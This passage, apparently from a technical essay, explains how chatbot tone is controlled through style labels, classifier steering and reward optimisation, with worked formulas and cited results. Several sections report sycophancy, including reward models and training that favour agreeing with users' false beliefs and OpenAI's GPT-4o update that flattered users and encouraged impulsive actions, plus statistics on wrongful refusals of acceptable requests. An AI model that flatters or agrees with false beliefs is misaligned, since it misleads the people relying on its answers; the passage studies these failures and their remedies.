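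The chatbot could match the classifier more often than the classifier matched the original styles because the chatbot had learned each style as the classifier labels it. People's judgements are better evidence because they don't depend on the classifier. They cover only ten common styles, but people recognised the labelled styles much more often than the 20% expected from guessing.

The labels didn't significantly change ratings for empathy, relevance or engagement, but humanness fell from 4.10 to 3.77 when the 75% version used its labels, possibly because people rarely keep up a single style through a whole conversation. Some replies were also odd. The Scholarly reply to a student of English began "Psychology is a very interesting subject." The Knowledgeable label made the reply to a remark about Bach sound expert, but the reply placed his birth in Bavaria instead of Thuringia.

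### Steering with a separate classifier

Bayes' rule also suggests a way to control tone without retraining the language model. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) kept an existing model for p(reply | context) and attached a small classifier for p(label | reply). Before each new token, the classifier estimates the probability of the desired tone from the model's internal activity. The software then makes small changes to that activity, calculated to raise the estimate, usually in 3 to 10 rounds, and the model generates the token from the altered state. A further term keeps the altered model close to the original, because otherwise the text soon turns into nonsense that the classifier still scores highly. The method is an early relative of activation steering, but it calculates new changes at every token instead of adding one fixed vector.

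Smith and colleagues compared it with their chatbot trained on 75% labelled examples.

| Task | Method | Replies with the requested style | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | Trained labels | 82.2% | 3.0 seconds |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Plug-and-play | 76.7% | 69.4 seconds |
| 217 styles | Trained labels | 7.1% | 1.7 seconds |
| 217 styles | Plug-and-play | 1.7% | 45.6 seconds |

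The 7.1% is lower than the earlier figures partly because each reply in this test began with a few words from a real reply, often in another style. For sentiment, training the classifier for plug-and-play steering took 0.4 hours, against 10.5 hours for the labelled chatbot. Steering suits a developer who wants to try one simple contrast, but for a chatbot with many tones and many users, the extra time it adds to each reply soon exceeds the time saved in training.

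### The reply's tone and the user's feeling

A label such as "angry" could describe the reply or the person receiving it, so the two meanings need separate tokens. An angry customer usually needs a calm answer, but a model trained with one "angry" label for both may answer angrily.

In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), Rashkin, Smith and colleagues tested labels for the user's feeling. They collected 24,850 conversations in which one person described an emotional experience and another responded. They then used a classifier trained on 32 emotions to put the most likely label in front of the text, so "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!" Some of their chatbots wrote replies, while others chose from existing replies, which the researchers also labeled with the classifier. For comparison, they tried topic labels instead of emotion labels.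 People rated the empathy of the replies from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | No label | Emotion label | Topic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses replies, smaller model | 3.76 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| Chooses replies, larger model | 3.71 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Writes replies | 3.25 | 3.16 | 3.09 |

The larger model's gain is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and topic labels did at least as well. The smaller model's drop with emotion labels is better supported, at about twice its standard error. So these results give little evidence that naming the user's feeling makes replies more empathetic. *ValueNet* (2021), a study of human values in conversation, later reported that emotion labels reduced perplexity on the same conversations from 13.48 to 12.32 for DialoGPT, a chatbot model. This means the model predicted the real replies better, which doesn't show that its own replies sounded more caring.

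The weak result makes sense because a classifier that reads only the user's message can't add information that the message lacks. Its label helps only if the chatbot would have missed the user's feeling on its own, and a more capable chatbot will miss it less often. A label for the reply's tone does add information, because the message doesn't determine whether the reply will be blunt or playful.

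### Letting the model choose the label

Someone still has to choose the tone of each reply, and choosing it from the conversation is difficult. When Smith and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the next message's style from the previous message alone, it was right 2.1% of the time. Giving these guesses to the 75% chatbot raised its perplexity on real replies to 11.14, from 10.15 with no label. Labels based on both the real reply and the previous message lowered it to 9.44.

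The developer can also put the label at the start of the reply and train the model to predict it along with the words that follow. The model then gives each label an ordinary next-token probability, p(label | context). The developer can read and change this probability, which would otherwise be hidden in the model's default tone.

There are good measurements of how training with labels affects refusals, but not of how it affects tone. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on replies that began with either a "refuse" token or a "respond" token. They tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 similar ones it should answer. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the 1,000 requests it refused with the share of its refusals that were justified. Training with the tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to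 0.940 before anyone adjusted the tokens' probabilities.

The developer can also set a threshold, so that the model refuses whenever the refusal token's probability exceeds, say, 0.1. With a single refusal token, this threshold increased refusals of acceptable requests from 13.3% to 22.8%. With separate tokens for five kinds of refusal, applying the threshold to only two of them raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and increased refusals of acceptable requests only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A developer could similarly let the model start a playful reply only when the playful label's probability is high, and set no threshold for the other tones.

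The model didn't always act on its own label. After the refusal token, it refused in 1,019 of 1,048 cases. After the response token, it answered in 277 of 323 and refused in the other 46. In many of the mismatches after a refusal token, the model disclaimed any personal opinion and then answered from the general consensus, which was often sensible. Mismatches would probably be more common with tone labels, because tones overlap more than refusals and answers do.

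### Combinations the data lacks

A label has to work in every kind of conversation, but some tones are very rare in some kinds. Suppose a dataset has a million exchanges, 1% of them begin with abuse, and 2% of the replies to abuse are warm. That gives 200 warm replies to abuse. If the classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly marks 5% of the other 9,800 replies as warm, the warm label will be on 160 warm replies and 490 others. A model that exactly learned the mix of replies under that label would answer an abusive user warmly only about a quarter of the time when given the label.

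It may do better by borrowing from warm replies elsewhere, as Ficler and Goldberg's model did when it wrote about film plots in a personal voice. But this is unreliable. In *Seen to Unseen*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) say that chatbots with several controls generally perform poorly on new combinations of attributes. They got better results by training a model to keep its representations of the attributes separate.

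Tsai and colleagues compared trained labels with a form of weighted decoding that uses classifiers to re-rank the possible words. They used the same classifiers to measure how often the messages had the requested tone, and people rated the match from 1 to 5 for three of the four tones.

| Tone | Share of training text | Match: trained label | Match: re-ranking | People's rating: trained label | People's rating: re-ranking |
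|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 30.6% | 70.0% | 42.5% | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Positive | 39.7% | 17.5% | 65.0% | 3.48 | 3.42 |
| Empathetic | 27.7% | 21.5% | 31.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Negative | 6.6% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 2.78 | 2.86 |

With trained labels, the model did worst on the rarest tone, as expected, but it also did badly on the most common one. Formality was easier, probably because it has characteristic words such as "please". For positive messages, people rated trained labels and re-ranking almost the same. Re-ranking scored far higher in the automatic test, but it had an unfair advantage there because the test scored messages with the same classifier that re-ranking used to choose words.

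Guidance does little when the training data lacks a combination of label and situation, such as a warm reply to abuse. It multiplies the difference that a label makes to the model's predictions, so it has no effect if the model predicts the same words after abuse with or without the warm label. Writing some of the missing examples is a more direct remedy, and Jain and colleagues' results with refusals suggest that it needn't take many. Their training data had about 10,000 refusals, and adding about 1,000 answers to acceptable requests that resembled unsuitable ones cut wrongful refusals from 32.9% to 13.3%.

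## Why rewarding raters' approval settles on one tone

Most chatbots get their default tone from reward optimisation rather than from tone labels. The trained model can use the tone raters preferred far more often than the raters chose it.

### From votes to a reward

A vote records only which of two replies won. To turn votes into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write as:

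P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies. Only the gap between them matters, and rearranging the formula gives its size:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)]

If 60% of raters prefer a warm reply to a blunt one, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The reward model is a network trained to make the recorded votes as probable as possible under this formula.

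A 60–40 split in the votes could mean that six people in ten always want warmth, or that everyone wants it six times in ten. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and allowed tastes to vary with the user's message. It found that tastes differed significantly, mainly over style, including tone, length and formatting. Some of the disagreement therefore follows a pattern that a single average doesn't show.

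### From a reward to one tone

Reward optimisation with a KL penalty looks for the reply probabilities π that maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The starting model's probabilities are π₀. The KL term is the average of ln[π(reply)/π₀(reply)] over the trained model's replies. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the solution in this form:

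π*(reply) = π₀(reply) × e^(r(reply)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the trained model. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Z cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt, so training multiplies the odds of a warm reply over a blunt one by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If the gap is ln 1.5, the odds are multiplied by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the share of warm replies after training.

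| β | 60% prefer warm, start at 50% warm | 60% prefer warm, start at 20% warm | 51% prefer warm, start at 50% warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 27.3% | 51.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 93.5% | 59.9% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98.2% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give a warm or a blunt reply, training with a β of 1 reproduces the raters' 1.5-to-1 preference for warm replies. A β of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, which gives about 58 warm replies for every blunt one. Nearly everyone then gets the tone that a modest majority preferred, even though the reward model described the raters perfectly.

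With no penalty, the model would always use the tone the majority prefers, even if that majority were only 51%. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for extreme cases in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the model's output. They also object to the penalty itself because it preserves the starting model's tendencies. The middle column shows that at a β of 1, a model that started out mostly blunt stays mostly blunt, even though the majority prefers otherwise.

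Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for varied output. In the two-reply example, the bonus produces 60% warm replies from any starting point. They tested a version of the method on two small models and measured the distance between each model's output and the reward model's preferences. The distance was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 after standard training, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16.

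Matching the vote makes sense when a model stands in for a population, for example to help a restaurant chain estimate demand for a vegan dish, but it serves individual users less well. Suppose the 60% and the 40% are different people. If the model picks a tone at random in those proportions, 52% of users get the tone they want (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it is always warm, 60% do. A model that can't tell who wants which tone does best by giving everyone the majority's, so the only way to also satisfy the other 40% is to find out who they are or let them ask for the tone they want.

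The formula never reduces a tone's probability to zero if the starting model could produce it, so the blunt reply keeps a probability of 1.7% when β is 0.1. Real training may narrow the range of tones further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to the goal of maximising average reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that mark each output as valid or invalid. It predicts that when β is small and the model can't represent the ideal solution exactly, training will tend to concentrate on fewer and fewer of the valid outputs. For tone, that could mean the model repeats the same few warm phrases.

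### When the average reward misleads

A reward can also amplify qualities that nobody meant to encourage, if high-scoring replies have them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training amplifies agreement with a user's false belief. With gentle training, agreement increases when agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, the change is small because there is little agreement to amplify.

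Under stronger training, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, the tenth is charming and scores 2, and every correction scores 0.5. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.2. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with a β of 2 reduces agreement slightly, to 48%. Stronger training, with a β of 0.5, raises it to 70%, because the exponential gives the charming reply so much weight.

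Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy, and choosing from more replies increased it further. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.

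*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar weakness in reward models that can identify the right answer on their own. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, five such models switched to the user's wrong suggestion in 21.9% to 55.3% of cases.

### What people's votes reward

Public votes give some idea of which tones win. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users send a message to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that adjusting for length and formatting changed the site's ranking of models. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the adjustment to emoji and tone. A language model was told to judge the manner of each reply, ignore its content, and sort it into one of five classes from very negative to very positive.

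Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other class except negative. Adjusting for tone, emoji and formatting moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the rankings and moved the more subdued Claude 3.7 up. Positive replies still had an advantage when the analysis left out formatting.

Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". The right tone depends on the message, and an overall preference for cheerfulness would badly serve people who make such requests. The analysis only observed existing replies, so cheerful replies may have won because they tended to be better answers. If tone alone explained the 64% win rate, the reward gap would be ln(64/36), or 0.58, and a β of 0.1 would turn even odds into 99.7% very positive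 replies.

Developers have an incentive to seek these votes. In April 2025, the site's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces software for measuring personality traits in models, cites concerns about that entry's verbose, emoji-heavy style.

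Other collections show weaker effects. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the replies people chose expressed slightly more joy and love, and slightly less anger, than the ones they rejected. Politeness markers were almost equally common in both. A reward model trained on such choices would probably learn to favour cheerfulness more than courtesy.

Agreement is a matter of content, but it often comes with a warm tone, so votes on it are also relevant. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) scored replies in three collections on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

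| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, paid raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, site users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter. Results also differed between collections when the user had made a mistaken moral claim. On Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points, but on Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. The tone and stance that a model settles on therefore depend on who votes and what question they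 answer.

A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the worked example. The comparison is rough because the replies differed in many ways besides agreeableness.

### Where reward models depart from people

The calculation so far assumed that the reward model copies people's tastes accurately. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by rewriting replies to exaggerate one quality at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each quality, they took 100 questions and asked three people to choose between the two versions. They compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

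The reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time on vague replies and replies full of jargon. Both strongly favoured lists, and their choices differed in only about 15% of cases. On flattery, the reward models resembled people, who chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while the language-model judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with such a judge could therefore produce a more flattering chatbot than people's votes would.

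Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to small imbalances in the reward models' training data. When only one of two replies contained jargon, raters had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Further training on examples in which the exaggerated version lost reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one quality at a time can redirect the pressure of training towards another bias.

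### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how quickly a change in the reward can reach users. OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

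The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

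Neither account gives the signals' weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change in one weight could reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the honest reply leads by 0.05, and training with a β of 0.1 reduces the share of flattering replies from 50% to 38%. If the weight is 0.8, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, and the same training raises that share from 50% to 73%.

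OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence of safety because such trials use measures like thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, much the same kind of signal that had probably caused the shift. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

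By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good.

### How similar the defaults are

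Reward optimisation explains why one model settles on one tone, but different companies' models may settle on different ones because their raters, starting models and penalties differ. Their tones will converge only as far as the raters have similar tastes or the companies copy one another.

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 18 models and found that their default personas clustered, which is some evidence of convergence. Personality questionnaires are a more doubtful source. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) criticises testing language models for the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits.

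Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports that seven models, most of them now old, described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. Raters would plausibly reward all three traits, but a self-description is weak evidence of how a model sounds when it explains a tax form. Caoui studied actual replies and found that models differ systematically in stylistic features such as tone. Current models may therefore share a broadly agreeable manner but express it differently.

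### A character chosen by its makers

A single tone has advantages when a developer chooses it deliberately. People who use an assistant every day know what to expect, and a company that builds a product on it can test one tone thoroughly instead of twenty. A stable tone also makes an angry message less likely to get an angry answer.

Developers who choose a model's character deliberately can also leave out traits that win raters' approval, such as the false praise that Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude forbids. OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT's default personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful of different values and experience". People can read such a description, criticise it and compare it with the model's behaviour. When a tone emerges from millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, no one has to describe or defend it.

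Raters' votes also can't determine what an assistant is for. Someone had to choose between See and colleagues' most engaging chatbot and their best listener. Someone also has to choose how warm an assistant should be, because warmth can make its answers less accurate.

Describing the character a model should have doesn't ensure that training produces it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested a reward model that scores replies on separate, readable criteria. The researchers fitted it to the choices of Gemma, a language model that used Claude's constitution as guidance when judging replies. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could correct it. Training with a penalty for sycophancy made three models less likely to change their assessment of a text when the user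 said they liked or disliked it.

The wording of a scoring guide can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for admirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that might lead an automated judge to reward agreement. They trained a small model with guides that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the guides that emphasised them. Values picked at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. A developer who asks for a supportive character should therefore specify that support includes telling users when they are wrong.

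Even a well-designed character gives everyone the same default. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised to let users choose from several default personalities. A developer can both give the model a carefully designed default tone and train it to change tone on request.

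## Tone labels compared with a tone reward

A developer who wants polite replies can train a model on text labeled "polite", or reward the model whenever a classifier judges its reply polite. The same classifier can also assign the labels. For one choice of reward, the two methods have the same ideal result, which makes it easier to see how they differ.

### When the two methods coincide

With a KL penalty, the ideal outcome of reward optimisation is the starting model with each reply's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled. Suppose the reward is β times the logarithm of the probability that the labeller gives the reply the label:

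reward = β × ln p(label | context, reply)

Dividing by β leaves the logarithm, and the exponential undoes it:

π*(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × p(label | context, reply)

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is also proportional to p(reply | context, label), as long as the starting model π₀ matches the labeled text. The ideal rewarded model is then exactly the label-conditioned model. In the earlier tenant example, both methods take the warm reply from a third as likely as the blunt one to six times as likely.

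Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make a general version of this argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the starting model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. The developer then decides separately which mix of replies to aim for and how to reach it. Training on a reward is one way to reach that mix, and weighted decoding, plug-and-play steering and conditional training are others.

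The match depends on how the reward is scaled. If the reward is ln p(label | context, reply), without the factor of β, the odds of the warm reply rise by a factor of 18^(1/β) rather than 18, because the labeller was 18 times as likely to mark the warm reply as warm as to mark the blunt one as warm (90% against 5%). The table includes only the two replies in the example.

| Training | Odds of the warm reply multiplied by | Share of warm replies |
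|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25.0% |
| Reward, β = 2 | 4.2 | 58.6% |
| Label, or reward with β = 1 | 18 | 85.7% |
| Reward, β = 0.5 | 324 | 99.1% |

Halving β to 0.5 has the same effect as applying classifier-free guidance with a strength of 2 to whole replies. In practice, guidance works token by token, so it produces somewhat different text.

Many tone rewards use the classifier's probability instead of its logarithm, which changes what the model is trained to produce. Suppose a classifier assigns two replies a 5% and a 0.1% probability of being warm. Conditioning on a warm label divides the second reply's frequency relative to the first by fifty, but a reward equal to the probability gives them nearly the same score.

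In practice, both methods miss their target, but in different ways. Next-token training penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that carries the label, so a model that can't match the target exactly tends to cover all of it, along with some unwanted text. Reward training penalises the model for writing what the target rarely contains, so the model can drop whole kinds of warm reply with little penalty. The KL penalty may matter less in practice than in the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early, once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point.

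The practical differences are therefore the number of training targets and the strength of each. A labelled model learns one target per label in a single round of training, each at the strength the labelled text implies. Ordinary reward training has one target, and the developer chooses its strength.

### A direct test with film dialogue

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, compared the methods on politeness. They trained a classifier on 5,480 requests, half polite and half rude, from Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. When trained only on the Wikipedia requests, the classifier correctly labelled 85.0% of new Wikipedia requests and 70.2% of those from Stack Exchange. It made some odd judgements on film dialogue, which is even less like Wikipedia requests. For example, it gave "they were in a car accident"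 a politeness score of 0.10 out of 1, perhaps because it had partly confused bad news with rudeness.

The chatbots learned to write the third turn of three-turn exchanges, using 245,000 examples from film scripts. The labelled chatbot had a single politeness label. During training, the software multiplied the label's embedding by the classifier's score for the real reply, so the label could take any value from 0 to 1. The rewarded chatbot combined ordinary next-token training with a reward for its own replies, equal to the classifier's score minus 0.5. It had no KL penalty, but the next-token training similarly kept it close to film dialogue.

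For comparison, a third chatbot averaged the base chatbot's word probabilities with those of a model trained only on polite lines. A fourth picked the most relevant polite line from the films, and a fifth picked its reply from ten stock phrases such as "no problem." Two raters scored every chatbot's reply to each of 300 conversations for politeness and for quality, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the classifier's average score.

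| Chatbot | Politeness | Quality | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 |
| Labelled | 3.63 | 3.39 | 0.72 |
| Rewarded | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 |
| Averaged with polite model | 3.23 | 3.05 | 0.61 |
| Existing polite lines | 3.57 | 3.15 | 0.88 |
| Ten stock phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 |

The labelled and rewarded chatbots were both significantly more polite than the base chatbot, and neither differed significantly from it in quality. They didn't differ significantly from each other in politeness. Niu and Bansal list the chatbots that the rewarded one significantly beat on quality, and the labelled one isn't among them. The stock phrases weren't significantly more polite than the labelled chatbot, and their quality was significantly lower, so a high politeness score on its own is easy to get.

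The comparison was fair but small. Agreement between the raters, corrected for chance, was 0.46 for politeness and 0.35 for quality, so a real difference of a tenth of a point could easily have gone unnoticed. Surprisingly, the labelled chatbot got a higher classifier score than the rewarded one, which was trained directly to raise that score. The reward was probably weak compared with the influence of ordinary film dialogue, and a stronger one would probably have made the replies politer but somewhat lower in quality.

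Some replies show that both methods can add politeness without much understanding. When one character described a man's lips twisting into a smile, the labelled chatbot answered "your lips are well" and the rewarded one answered "your lips are so beautiful", both complimenting the speaker instead of the man.

### Rudeness on request

The labelled chatbot could also be neutral or rude. In a separate test, Niu and Bansal asked it for politeness scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. They had earlier tried a version with three unrelated labels, for replies that the classifier scored above 0.8, between 0.2 and 0.8, and below 0.2. Raters gave these scores for politeness:

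| Version | Asked to be polite | Asked to be neutral | Asked to be rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graded label | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.19 |
| Three separate labels | 3.52 | 3.09 | 2.93 |

With the graded label, each step down was significant, but with separate labels, "rude" replies were barely ruder than neutral ones. A graded label may work better because every training example helps train the same embedding, whereas the embedding for a separate rude label is trained only on rude replies. But there are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. An average rating of 1.19 means that at least four in five ratings were the lowest possible, yet the classifier gave the same chatbot's rude replies an average of 0.25, which is rude but not extreme. The two versions were also tested separately.

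The rewarded chatbot did not have this range of tones. To make it rude, the researchers would have had to reverse the sign of the reward and train another chatbot. Niu and Bansal consider this an advantage of labels, because a reward of this kind pushes tone in only one direction at a time.

They also make two arguments for the reward. First, a classifier that supplies rewards keeps evaluating what the chatbot writes, whereas one that supplies labels evaluates existing text once, before training. Second, some messages have no natural polite answer. Most people asked for a name just give it, and a chatbot that is always polite might add "My humble name is". A reward lets the chatbot be only as polite as the conversation permits. Suppose 1% of replies to such a question are elaborately polite. A polite label will produce one of those replies every time if the labeller never makes a mistake,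 whereas a reward that multiplies their odds by 20 will produce one 17% of the time.

That restraint depends on the details of the reward. Subtracting 0.5 from the classifier's score makes any reply scoring above 0.5 more probable. Niu and Bansal also tried subtracting the score of the chatbot's currently most probable reply, so that a new reply earned a positive reward only if it was more polite than that one. The threshold therefore rose as the chatbot became more polite. This version produced worse replies, and they suspected that it tends to settle on a few generic, very polite ones.

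They proposed combining the methods in later work to remedy the one-way push. The developer would put different politeness labels in front of the same message and reward each reply for matching its label.

### Learning from the model's own replies

Plain conditional training can't do much better than its examples. Given the warm label, an ideal model reproduces the mix of replies that carried the label, including the clumsy ones. Reward optimisation scores replies that the model writes itself, so the supply of examples is nearly unlimited. If a model answers an abusive message warmly 2% of the time, it will write about 20 warm replies in 1,000 attempts. Rewarding those replies can make them common, even if the original text contained no warm reply to anything similar. The model must already produce the wanted reply occasionally, because neither method can strengthen something that never appears.

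Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, found a way to get this benefit while still training on labels. Their method repeats a loop:

1. The language model continues a large set of openings, and a scorer rates each continuation.
2. The software sorts all the continuations by score and divides them into equal groups, usually five. Each group gets its own control token.
3. The model trains on every group with its token in front, using the ordinary next-token loss and a KL penalty that keeps it near the original model.
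4. The software puts the top group's token in front of the openings, collects new continuations, adds them to the pool and sorts again.

After training, the user asks for the top label. Each round of training raises the standard for that label. If every round replaced the whole pool, then after three rounds the top label would in theory mean the best 1 in 125 of the original model's continuations. The real loop keeps the old samples and applies the penalty, so the standard rises more slowly.

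Lu and colleagues compared Quark with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for optimising a reward. Both started from GPT-2. For toxicity, they took 10,000 harmless openings, generated 25 continuations of each, and counted the openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. For sentiment, they used openings with the opposite mood to the one they wanted in the continuation. They tested CTRL, the model with codes for sources and star ratings, only on sentiment.

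| Model | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity in toxicity test | Positive text after negative openings | Negative text after positive openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| CTRL | not tested | not tested | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.27 | 43.1% | 67.8% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.47 | 46.6% | 72.5% |

A larger version of GPT-2 was used to compute the perplexity of the generated text, and lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing. Quark did slightly better than PPO on every measure. People who compared pairs of continuations saw less of a difference in toxicity. On openings like those used in training, they judged each method's text less toxic in 12% of pairs. On story openings, they judged Quark's less toxic in 15% of pairs and PPO's in 8%. They also found Quark's text fluent and relevant more often than PPO's.

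Both methods did far better than CTRL, but CTRL had trained on different text and was not built for this task. A variant of Quark gives a better idea of what the loop adds. It always drew new samples from the original GPT-2, which amounts to conditional training on a fixed source of text. On a separate set of openings, 18.3% led to a toxic continuation with this variant, compared with 3.5% with the full loop. So labels alone removed most of the toxicity, and fresh samples from the improving model removed most of the rest.

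Keeping the lower groups also helped. When the researchers trained only on the top group, the toxic share dropped to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92 and the variety of word pairs fell by almost half. They suspected the model had overfitted to the best samples. Training on text labeled as bad can thus help keep a model's output varied, even if nobody asks for those labels.

The third test measured repetition and did not include PPO. See and colleagues' repetition label had failed for lack of repetitive examples, but Quark learned from GPT-2's own text, which contains many. In text from an ordinarily trained GPT-2, 69.2% of two-token sequences were repeats. Quark reduced this to 39.9%, and unlikelihood training, which directly penalises repeated tokens, reduced it to 24.1%. Combining the two reduced it to 18.8%, and people gave the combination an overall quality score of 3.87,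 compared with 3.00 for unlikelihood training alone and 2.77 for Quark alone.

The loop can shift what the labels mean, which is a drawback for a developer who wants every tone. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell over time under all five labels, including the worst. This is a natural result of ranking each text against a pool that keeps improving, so a "rude" label trained this way would gradually come to mean "less polite than the rest". Fixed cut-offs would keep the labels' meanings stable. The developer could also collect samples under every label instead of only the top one, though that would slow progress on the most wanted tone. When Lu and colleagues chose the label at random for each new sample, 10.9% of openings still led to a toxic continuation.

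### Rewarding the requested tone

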